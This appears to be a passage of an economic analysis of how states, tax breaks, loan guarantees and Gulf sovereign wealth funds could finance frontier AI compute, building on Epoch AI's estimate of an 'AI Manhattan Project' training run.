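The US government could afford to spend far more on AI than it does now. At the height of the space race it gave NASA about 0.8% of GDP, and the same share today would be roughly fifty times the whole Genesis commitment. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) estimates that spending on that scale could support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (FLOP) by the end of 2027. That is some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and about two years ahead of the trend when the paper was written. The paper neither predicts nor recommends such a project.

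### Epoch AI's calculation

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, equal to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's peak share comes to about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends the larger sum three years running and then uses all the chips for one run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, during which a dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year. In mid-2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 adjusts for chips reaching only part of their peak speed in a training run. The final 2 is based on the assumption that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

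Berg and Ho then reach a similar figure by counting the chips that American companies would own anyway. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that the training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and that companies would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have the computing power of 27 million H100s, which they say could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the settings of the first formula, the same chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, so the settings explain part of the difference between the two results.

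The two sums, $244 billion and $230 billion, are nearly the same. Berg and Ho assume that the government either buys the chips in place of the companies or takes control of the chips they have bought, so its programme does not add to private spending. Much of the speed-up comes from pooling, because the largest American project in 2025 had only a fraction of the country's compute. Putting all of that compute under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much, and Berg and Ho think this alone would bring scaling forward by about a year.

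Berg and Ho's estimate leaves out the disruption that pooling would cause. The country's AI chips are busy serving customers, so a government that took them over for 100 days would interrupt most of that business and would presumably have to compensate the owners. Pooling also depends on somebody continuing to buy chips. If private investors had withdrawn, the state could pool the existing stock once, but it would have to pay for every later addition itself. The estimate is therefore better evidence that a state could speed up AI scaling during a boom than that it could replace private investment.

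Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 gigawatts, looks too low, though it is already a little more than the output of the world's largest nuclear plant. They multiply the chips' power demand by a utilisation of 0.4, as if a chip running at 40% of its peak speed drew only 40% of its full power. It would draw much more than that. Without this factor, the cluster would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that American developers planned for 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also suggests a higher figure. It projects that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, even with somewhat less computing power and chips that are three years newer.

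### What has changed since 2025

Companies have bought chips faster than Berg and Ho expected. *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would have the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026. If the United States still has the 75% share that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in its dataset in early 2025, it would have about 39 million of them. The country has probably passed 27 million a year early, without a national project.

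Private spending has also surpassed the historical precedents. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up October forecasts of 2026 capex for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the total is about three times the Apollo-scale sum.

The project has not started, so the estimate needs later dates. If the government began in January 2027 and spent 0.8% of this year's GDP each year for three years, Berg and Ho's formula would give about 2.1 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2029, because chips should provide about 70% more computation per dollar than in 2025. But an earlier Epoch AI report considered whether ordinary commercial growth could produce a training run of about that size by the end of the decade. Apollo-scale spending on new chips would therefore no longer put the United States two years ahead of the old trend, and would probably do no more than keep the country on it.

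### Replacing the build-out or paying for the largest runs

The cost to the state depends mostly on whether it replaces all private investment in AI or pays only for the systems that train the largest models. The table compares annual costs with American GDP in 2026, which the IMF forecast in April to be $31.8 trillion. The costs of the 2028 and 2030 systems are extrapolated from the recent trend and assume that each system takes two years to build.

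| What the state pays for | $ billion a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All capex of the four companies at the 2026 level | 730 | 2.3% |
| The AI part of that capex | 550 | 1.7% |
| A $770 billion training system for 2030 | 385 | 1.2% |
| *NASA at its peak* | *255* | *0.8%* |
| *The Manhattan Project at its peak* | *127* | *0.4%* |
| A $140 billion training system for 2028 | 70 | 0.2% |
| One lab's compute at Anthropic's current rate | 40 | 0.1% |

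The second row uses a forecast in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) that roughly 75% of hyperscaler capex would go to AI. The United States could raise that much in a real emergency, but it would have to fund the equivalent of more than two Apollo programs at once, for as long as it wanted the build-out to continue. The amount needed to keep up would also rise. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to grow from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

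Paying for only the largest runs is much easier at first. A single run on rented chips would cost even less, about $1.8 billion on a 2026-class system, excluding power and salaries.

Exponential growth in costs would eventually outpace this approach too. An Apollo-scale budget, spent entirely on one training system over two years, would pay for a $510 billion system. On the current trend, the leading system should cost that much in about mid-2029. A budget as large as the four companies' present capex would keep up until late 2030, so nearly tripling the money would add only a little over a year. The extra time would be longer if costs grew more slowly, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected a cost of only $200 billion for the leading system of 2030.

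A state that wanted to fund one whole lab, including its experiments, would face a similar problem. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending, now close to $40 billion a year, is growing fourfold annually. If that continued, in about 16 months one lab would cost as much a year as NASA did at its peak.

These are full costs, and the funding gap would be smaller. The difference could be large for the whole build-out, which earns money in many ways, but small for a training run far past the economic wall. Wachter and Wachter's pessimistic case implies a gap of roughly $650 billion a year, which would be 2% of American GDP.

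### The United States, China, Europe, Japan and the Gulf

GDP limits how much a state can raise, while its deficit and interest bill give some idea of how much more it could raise. In the next table, GDP comes from IMF forecasts listed in *Largest economies in the world* (2026). The other figures cover all levels of government and come from the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), published in April. Net interest is the difference between the IMF's budget balances with and without interest.

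| | GDP, $ trillion | 0.8% of GDP, $ billion | Deficit, % of GDP | Net interest, % of GDP | Gross debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8 | 255 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 126 |
| China | 20.7 | 165 | not comparable | not comparable | not comparable |
| Germany | 5.3 | 43 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 65 |
| France | 3.6 | 28 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 118 |
| Italy | 2.7 | 22 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 138 |
| Japan | 4.5 | 36 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 204 |

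The United States has by far the largest economy but also the most strained budget. In October the IMF raised its forecast of the American deficit to 8.5% of GDP (Li, *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高*, 2026). The federal government's own deficit was $1.99 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September (Reuters, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026). Its net interest bill of $1.05 trillion exceeds its defence spending, which CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projected at $885 billion. An Apollo-scale AI programme would equal 29% of the defence budget, and replacing the four companies' capex would equal 82%. A $140 billion training system spread over two years would equal only 8% a year.

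China's official deficit leaves out much of the infrastructure spending that local governments finance through land sales and special borrowing companies, so the table gives no figure. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about two thirds the size of the American one. StatisticsTimes' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) shows China well ahead after adjusting for its lower prices. The adjusted comparison is better for construction, electricity and engineers' salaries, which China pays for at home, but the market rate matters for imports. For now, chips probably limit China more than money does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

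The six largest EU economies have a combined GDP of $16.2 trillion, so 0.8% would be $129 billion a year, enough for a system on the 2028 trend. However, that money is spread across separate national budgets. Germany has the most room to borrow, but the IMF expects it to use most of that room, partly for defence and infrastructure. France and Italy have less room. The EU borrowed jointly in response to the pandemic, and by February 2023 it had raised €158 billion, about 1% of its GDP, for grants under its recovery fund. This is a precedent for a joint AI programme of that size, although it was set during a crisis.

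Japan has the largest debt in the table but the smallest interest burden. Spending on the scale of Apollo would give it $36 billion a year, enough to pay for a 2026-type training system but only a quarter of the cost of the system that the trend projects for 2028. That 2028 system would cost Saudi Arabia, the largest Gulf economy, more than a tenth of its $1.3 trillion GDP. High oil prices help the Gulf states less than usual because the war has disrupted shipping. The IMF's forecasts assume that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The Gulf states' main resource for AI is their savings rather than their annual budgets.

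### Being able to pay and being allowed to

Borrowing even $730 billion looks possible for the United States, given how much it already borrows. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* that about a third of the country's publicly held debt, more than $10 trillion, falls due within 12 months. The Treasury has to refinance that and borrow roughly another $2 trillion for the deficit. Replacing the four companies' capex would add about 6% to that total. With ten-year bonds yielding a little over 5%, each year of such borrowing would add about $37 billion to annual interest.

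Lenders may also charge a state more on the rest of its debt if it borrows more to fund AI. If the extra borrowing raised rates by a tenth of a percentage point, refinancing $10 trillion would cost another $10 billion a year. In Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), the IMF reports that interest rates react more strongly to fiscal news when a country's debt is already high. AI would also have to compete for funds with defence, ageing populations and climate change, which Rodrigo Valdés, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, says are all pushing spending up.

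Congress decides whether the United States borrows more, and it has little existing spending to redirect. According to the House Budget Committee's *CBO Baseline February 2026* (2026), 75% of federal spending goes on interest and on programmes such as pensions and health care that continue without an annual vote. An AI programme would have to take money from the remaining quarter, which includes defence, or rely on new taxes or borrowing.

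But large deficits do not seem to have made American politicians frugal. President Trump promised Americans a $5,000 "dividend" if Republicans won the midterm elections. Sent to 200 million people, it would cost $1 trillion, more than the four companies will invest this year. In fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, the federal deficit reached $2.77 trillion. An AI programme of a few hundred billion dollars would thus depend mainly on whether voters and legislators want it more than other things, and a cheque for every household is easier to vote for than a data centre.

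The law gives the president some power to act without a new appropriation. Berg and Ho note that the Defense Production Act lets the government requisition energy supplies and give its own orders priority, and that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the pandemic. But the government would still have to pay for transformers it received ahead of other buyers, and the constitution requires compensation for property it takes, so these powers could speed up a funded project but could not fund it.

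### What an AI crash would do

The state would probably be asked to fund AI just after a crash, when it had less to spend and more people were asking for help. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat the state's finances as independent of how the AI industry is doing.

*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF credits AI investment with offsetting much of the damage from the war in the Middle East. Without that investment, growth and tax revenue would both suffer. Tax on capital gains is among the most exposed revenue, and people mostly pay it directly instead of through their employers. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026) shows that such direct payments rose by $75 billion, or 9%, over the first eight months of the fiscal year, which implies a total of about $900 billion. If a crash cut them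 by a fifth, the Treasury would lose about $180 billion over eight months, most of the cost of a year of Apollo-scale spending. A fifth may be too pessimistic, because direct payments also include tax on ordinary self-employment income.

Political support could fall further than revenue. Legislators would have to explain why taxpayers should buy data centres that investors had just decided were worth little, while unemployment was rising and savers had lost money. An argument about China might persuade legislators, but it would come from companies whose last forecasts had been wrong.

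If AI investment collapsed, government borrowing costs could fall or rise. Li reports the view that financing AI infrastructure is helping to push interest rates up, so less of it might make government borrowing cheaper. Frightened investors also often buy government bonds, which lowers borrowing costs. But the same article warns that a fall in AI assets and worries about public debt could make each other worse, and a government with $10 trillion to refinance would be especially vulnerable to that.

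A crash, however, could make compute very cheap. Suppose used chips and data centres sold for 30% of their original cost. The AI part of the four companies' 2026 capex, $550 billion new, would then cost $165 billion, less than the government would spend in an Apollo-scale year. In the R + S rule, a crash lowers C. It also lowers R, because customers are paying less, but it might not change a strategic funder's S. A run could therefore become worth buying for such a funder for the first time just after everyone else had given up on it.

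The supply of cheap chips would depend on why companies had stopped scaling. If people stopped paying for AI altogether, chips would stand idle and their owners would sell. But a company that sees no profit in a larger model may still earn plenty by running the one it has, and it would not sell its chips at 30% of cost. The biggest owners also have profitable businesses outside AI and could wait for a better price. The more likely sellers are indebted data-centre firms and labs that have promised to buy more compute than they can use.

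A state that did buy used chips and sites cheaply could rely on them only for a while. Old chips wear out and use more power for the same work, and second-hand sites might not connect into one system. Buying used chips would also mean ordering fewer new ones from Nvidia and its suppliers, which would already have lost most of their customers. They might then cut the research and factories needed for the next tenfold increase. The state could get one or two large runs cheaply and then have to pay for much of the supply chain needed for a third.

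### Chips, power and time

A government that decided to spend in 2027, with the private boom still under way, would be limited more by supply than by money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because capacity from outside suppliers was delayed. Memory chips are also scarce, and Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Extra public money would at first mostly raise prices or take chips from private buyers.

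In the longer run, supply is hard to predict. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip makers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run by the end of the decade, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The main uncertainties included high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip. The study also found that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity by planning three to five years ahead.

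Very large sites are slow to build even for rich companies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites Meta's Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts that will take four to five years. Berg and Ho think a government could build faster by giving its orders priority and drawing on nearby power stations. They admit that the smaller test runs needed before a very large run also take time, and that extra money cannot make it possible to do them all at once.

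Most of these shortages would ease if private buyers left. Memory makers would have stock to sell, and half-finished data centres would come with grid connections that had taken years to obtain. A war over Taiwan would worsen the shortages. It might give Washington its strongest motive to spend, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the government could be unable to buy them even if it had the money.

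## Indirect subsidy through energy, land, permits, taxes and guarantees

The US government puts little money directly into frontier AI, but it helps companies build data centres by leasing them land, speeding up their permits and letting them pay tax later. It could also guarantee their debts. Indirect subsidies like these lower the cost or risk of a private project, but most of the money still has to come from elsewhere.

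### Land, permits and electricity

President Trump set out much of this help in July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers data centres and the power plants and chip factories that supply them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Agencies have to look for environmental reviews that such projects can skip, and wildlife officials have to assess ten years of routine construction together instead of project by project. Trump also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, guarantees and grants. He gave no cost estimate, and any spending depends on Congress, as with the Genesis Mission.

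The same month, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Its largest project is at a fifth site, a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans a 10-gigawatt campus with 10 gigawatts of new power generation. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), $33.3 billion for gas plants there will come from Japan as part of a trade agreement, and SB Energy will invest $4.2 billion in power lines. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

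The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, on the site of another uranium plant. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion.

Saving time matters much more than cheap land to a project of that size. Suppose a company has bought $10 billion of chips and has to wait six months for a power connection. At 8% a year, the money tied up in the chips costs it $0.4 billion. The chips also lose roughly 15% of their value, or $1.5 billion, over those six months because compute is getting cheaper. A careful company would order the chips later, but it would still lose six months of revenue. The Paducah site already has transmission capacity, water and fibre-optic cable, which could save a developer years.

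Officials are also using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centres, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Projects on federal land still face obstacles. Kentucky's regulators have yet to approve the power contract at Paducah, and Brookfield does not expect to finish building until 2031. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the Energy Department invited proposals for data centres at Oak Ridge in Tennessee but did not take them up. The supply of sites is still growing, and in November the Army offered land at nine bases, according to EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026).

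The Federal Power Act also lets the energy secretary order a power station to keep running in an emergency, and in May 2025 Secretary Wright used it to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing on schedule. Such an order preserves some supply for everyone on the grid, but it doesn't add the gigawatts a new campus needs. In January 2026 the administration went further and intervened in PJM, the power market that serves much of the eastern United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) forecasts that this will lead to the largest development of power plants in American history, with hyperscalers paying for the power whether they use it or not.

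### Writing off chips at once

A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years. A July 2025 tax law permanently allows American companies to deduct the whole cost of most equipment, including computers, in the first year.

Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips. At a tax rate of 21%, the deductions save it $2.1 billion in total, whichever schedule it uses. If it deducts everything at once, it has the whole $2.1 billion now. If it deducts $2 billion at the end of each of five years, it saves $0.42 billion each time. At a discount rate of 8%, those savings are worth this much today, in billions of dollars:

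0.42 × (1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴ + 1/1.08⁵) ≈ 1.68

The immediate write-off is therefore worth about $0.42 billion more.

The ordinary US schedule is more generous than five equal deductions. A table from the textbook publisher Cengage lists the yearly deductions for five-year property, which includes computers, as 20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76%. The deductions span six years because the tax rules treat the equipment as if the company began using it halfway through the first year. If each deduction falls at the end of its year, the savings are worth $1.70 billion, and writing everything off at once is worth $0.40 billion more.

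Even that overstates the gain, because it assumes that the company waits a year for the first 20% but gets the full write-off today. In practice, it would claim either one on the same tax return. If both start on the same date, the ordinary schedule is worth $1.84 billion and the write-off adds only $0.26 billion, or 2.6% of the price of the chips. The gain over the previous law was initially even smaller, because companies could already deduct 40% immediately in 2025, although that allowance was shrinking each year (Joint Committee on Taxation, 2025).

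The write-off does much more for cash flow. In the first year the company keeps $1.68 billion more than it would under the ordinary schedule, then repays it through higher taxes over the next five years, so the Treasury is in effect giving it an interest-free loan. If the company buys more chips every year, the tax savings on new chips can cover the repayments on older ones. Once its purchases level off, its tax bill rises toward what it would be under the ordinary schedule.

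The effect is already visible in company accounts. PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout* reports that Amazon's current US taxes fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion in a year when its pretax US profit rose by 44.5%. Some of that drop came from a separate deduction for research. The American Prospect (2026) reports an estimate that depreciation alone saved Microsoft close to $12 billion and Amazon $6.5 billion last year. The companies will pay much of this tax later.

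The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the write-off would cost the government $362.7 billion across all industries from 2025 to 2034. Technology companies claimed 13% of such deductions in 2022, and the same share of the total would be about $48 billion, which is probably far too low for the AI boom. The committee projected that corporations in technology, drugs, oil and gas, and defence would together bring forward about $178 billion of deductions into 2026. That is a quarter of what four hyperscalers are on course to invest this year, though some of their investment goes abroad or into buildings, which mostly do not qualify.

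The tax deduction subsidizes profitable companies first, though they need it least, because a lab that is losing money has no tax bill to reduce. Such a lab can carry the deduction forward to later years, or rent from a profitable company that claims the deduction and perhaps passes on some of the saving.

State and local tax breaks can be worth more than the write-off. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Without an exemption, a 6% sales tax would add $0.6 billion to the price of the $10 billion of chips. The company could deduct that tax too, so the exemption is worth about $0.47 billion after federal tax, nearly twice the value of the write-off. The company saves again when it replaces the chips if the exemption is still in force.

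In Ohio, Pike County (2026) published draft terms in November that would exempt each building on the OpenAI campus from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, schools and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if the developer builds all 17 planned buildings. Only $120 million of this is guaranteed even if no building opens, so the county would lose most of the money if the AI boom ended early.

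### OpenAI and the backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could help finance AI. In the fullest published account, from The Blaze, she said it "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against each dollar of its own money. Friar answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips.

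She backtracked the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout and that if one company failed, others would take its place (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). On 6 November Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Tom's Hardware). A day later, officials said a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

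These denials ruled out less than they seemed to. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure in March 2025, and for a broader semiconductor tax credit that October. Trump's own order of July 2025 listed loan guarantees among the ways to support data centres. The government also lends to the power companies that supply them. Two weeks after Friar's remarks, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

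Sacks' reason for refusing a bailout makes sense if one lab fails because it was badly run, but it would not apply if investors abandoned all the labs at once. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm points out that Sacks also said a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can’t afford to go backwards". Storm takes this as support for Friar's request. That seems too strong, since Sacks then repeated that he opposed bailing out individual companies. Still, fear of a recession is why governments rescue industries. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus suggests governments might bail out AI giants if the losses spread to banks and pension funds. Ma adds that airlines received federal rescues after the attacks of September 2001 and again during the pandemic.

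OpenAI has since found a private backstop in Nvidia, which is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will cover the loss in value, up to $105 billion. Nvidia's shareholders carry this risk instead of taxpayers. But Nvidia is most likely to have to pay during an AI crash, when its own chip sales would have collapsed. The government might then be asked to rescue Nvidia.

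### How a guarantee moves the loss

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $8 billion for a year. The lender could earn 5% on a safe loan, but thinks this developer has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the lender would get back only $4 billion. To earn 5% on average, it has to charge about 11.1%, or $889 million in interest.

If the government guarantees the loan, the lender charges 5%, or $400 million. The developer saves $489 million if it survives, which it has a 90% chance of doing, so the guarantee is worth $440 million to it on average. Taxpayers have a 10% chance of paying $4.4 billion, which also comes to $440 million on average. The guarantee moves the expected loss from the developer, who would otherwise pay for it in interest, to taxpayers, and the data centre remains just as likely to fail.

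The government can charge a fee to cover that loss, which leaves little subsidy. If it charges nothing, the guarantee still looks cheap beside a grant, because American budget rules generally require Congress to set aside only its expected cost. Here, $440 million would support an $8 billion loan.

This advantage shrinks as the project gets worse. In the earlier example, a $100 billion training run returns $40 billion. If the government guaranteed a loan for the whole cost and everyone knew what the run would return, taxpayers would be certain to lose $60 billion plus interest, so the guarantee would be a grant paid later.

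### When households pay for the grid

Other electricity customers can subsidise a data centre without any vote in Congress. A power company usually recovers the cost of new lines and power stations through its rates, and state regulators decide how much each group of customers pays.

Suppose a power company spends $2 billion on equipment for a data centre and recovers it from customers at $200 million a year. The data centre uses 40% of the company's electricity and pays 40% of the new cost. The other customers pay the remaining $120 million a year for equipment they didn't need. If there are a million households, each pays $120 a year, or $200 if the data centre closes. But a data centre that pays for all its own equipment and contributes to the cost of the existing network can lower everyone else's bills.

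A data centre's demand can push up the market price of electricity for everyone until new plants open, even if the data centre has paid for its own power lines. The price evidence doesn't establish how large this effect is. Parameter, a news site, reports that household electricity costs rose 6% in 2025, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of data centres from the effects of fuel prices and repairs to old grids.

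The administration has responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. On 4 March 2026, seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to provide or pay for enough new generation to meet their data centres' demand and to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the voluntary pledge as industry self-commitment rather than a new legal mandate.

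In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, officials respond to doubts about enforcement by noting that more than 300 organisations, including power companies and data-centre developers, have now signed, and that state governors back it. This support makes the promises more likely to end up in binding contracts, but the signatures alone create no penalty for breaking them.

If the companies keep their word, the government will have helped them get power sooner but not more cheaply. Their promise to pay for power whether or not they use it matters most in a crash, when it would keep households from paying for unused power plants. That protection depends on the company being able to pay. Amazon could keep paying for years, but a small developer might go bankrupt as soon as its only tenant left.

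### Why somebody still has to invest

Tax breaks, like strategic money, matter most near the economic wall. Suppose a company with plenty of other profits is considering a $100 billion training system made up entirely of equipment. Under the ordinary depreciation schedule and a 6% sales tax, it needs about $109 billion of revenue, in today's money, to break even. With the immediate write-off and no sales tax, it needs $100 billion. A system that would bring in $105 billion would therefore be profitable only with the tax breaks. But the cost of training systems is growing so fast that, if revenue stayed the same, the tax breaks would postpone the wall by less than six weeks.

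They would not make the run that returns $40 billion profitable. With a full immediate write-off, the Treasury in effect pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the revenue, so it would bear $12.6 billion of the $60 billion loss. The company would still lose $47.4 billion, or more if it had no other profits to deduct the loss from.

Free electricity infrastructure would not be enough either. The power plants and lines for the Ohio campus cost about $37.5 billion, while Deutscher reports that the campus should hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. If the chips cost $300 billion, paying for all the plants and lines would cover about a ninth of the total. The government could pay for more, but Trump's order relies on private money coming first. Under the order, federal aid for less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to trigger a federal environmental review. If investors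 left and the government had to cover more than half, the project would lose that presumption.

A guarantee could take scaling furthest past the wall, because it lets private investors risk little of their own money. Suppose a $10 billion data centre has a 40% chance of bringing in $15 billion and a 60% chance of bringing in $4 billion. On average it brings in $8.4 billion, so anyone paying the full cost should refuse. But with a government-guaranteed loan of $9 billion at 5%, the investor puts in only $1 billion and has a 40% chance of keeping $5.55 billion after repaying the loan. On average, the investor gains $1.22 billion and taxpayers lose $3.27 billion.

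This works only as long as somebody believes in the $15 billion. If investors became sure the data centre would bring in only $4 billion, none would put in even the first $1 billion, and the government would have to pay the full cost or abandon the project.

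## Gulf sovereign wealth funds

AI projects need initial investors even with a government guarantee. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds are obvious candidates because they can wait decades for a return and their governments have political reasons to be involved in AI. The largest, in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), hold about $5 trillion, according to Semafor. They already own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though they seem to have paid the same price as other investors.

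### The main investors

The UAE has the most sovereign wealth, $3.08 trillion in March 2026 according to The National (2026), and most of it belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority manages long-term savings, while Mubadala invests more actively. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mubadala had invested $26.2 billion by early October, more than any other Gulf fund.

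MGX invests in AI and the chips and data centres behind it. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded it. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He has more freedom than any American official to weigh profit against security, because he does not have to ask a legislature.

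Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has a mandate to make the economy less dependent on oil, so it spends heavily at home. It backs Humain, which builds data centres and invests in labs. The Qatar Investment Authority invests the country's gas wealth and backed xAI in December 2024. The Kuwait Investment Authority has invested in AI mainly through infrastructure.

The funds could not spend their $5 trillion quickly. Much of it is in property, private companies and domestic projects, and selling hundreds of billions of dollars of shares would take time and push prices down. Their annual investment is a better guide to what they can spend. Martin cites a forecast that they will invest $136 billion across all industries in 2026, which is under 3% of their assets. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*.

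### How the money reaches compute

Gulf sovereign wealth funds finance AI scaling most directly by buying new shares in a lab, which can then spend the cash on compute. In the first half of 2026, MGX joined xAI's $20 billion round, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round and OpenAI's $122 billion round, and then took part in another Anthropic round of $65 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). These totals include money from all investors, so they give little indication of how much MGX paid. Humain put $3 billion into the xAI round and later received SpaceX shares for its stake, according to Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026).

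Gulf funds also buy data centres jointly with American firms. MGX and BlackRock run a $30 billion infrastructure partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Kuwait's fund joined it in 2025, according to BlackRock. In July 2026 the partners completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which has 51 campuses. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the Kuwaiti fund's infrastructure arm, values Aligned at about $40 billion. The purchase money went to Aligned's previous owners rather than into new chips.

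The third route is to build at home. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest outside the United States. G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hancock gives the same figure for the whole campus, but that seems implausibly low for 5 gigawatts.

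Only the first 200 megawatts are close to opening. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported the original schedule, but in late October *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes) gave the opening date only as 2026. Gulf Today (2025) cites an estimate that 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips, at most a quarter of a frontier training system in 2026.

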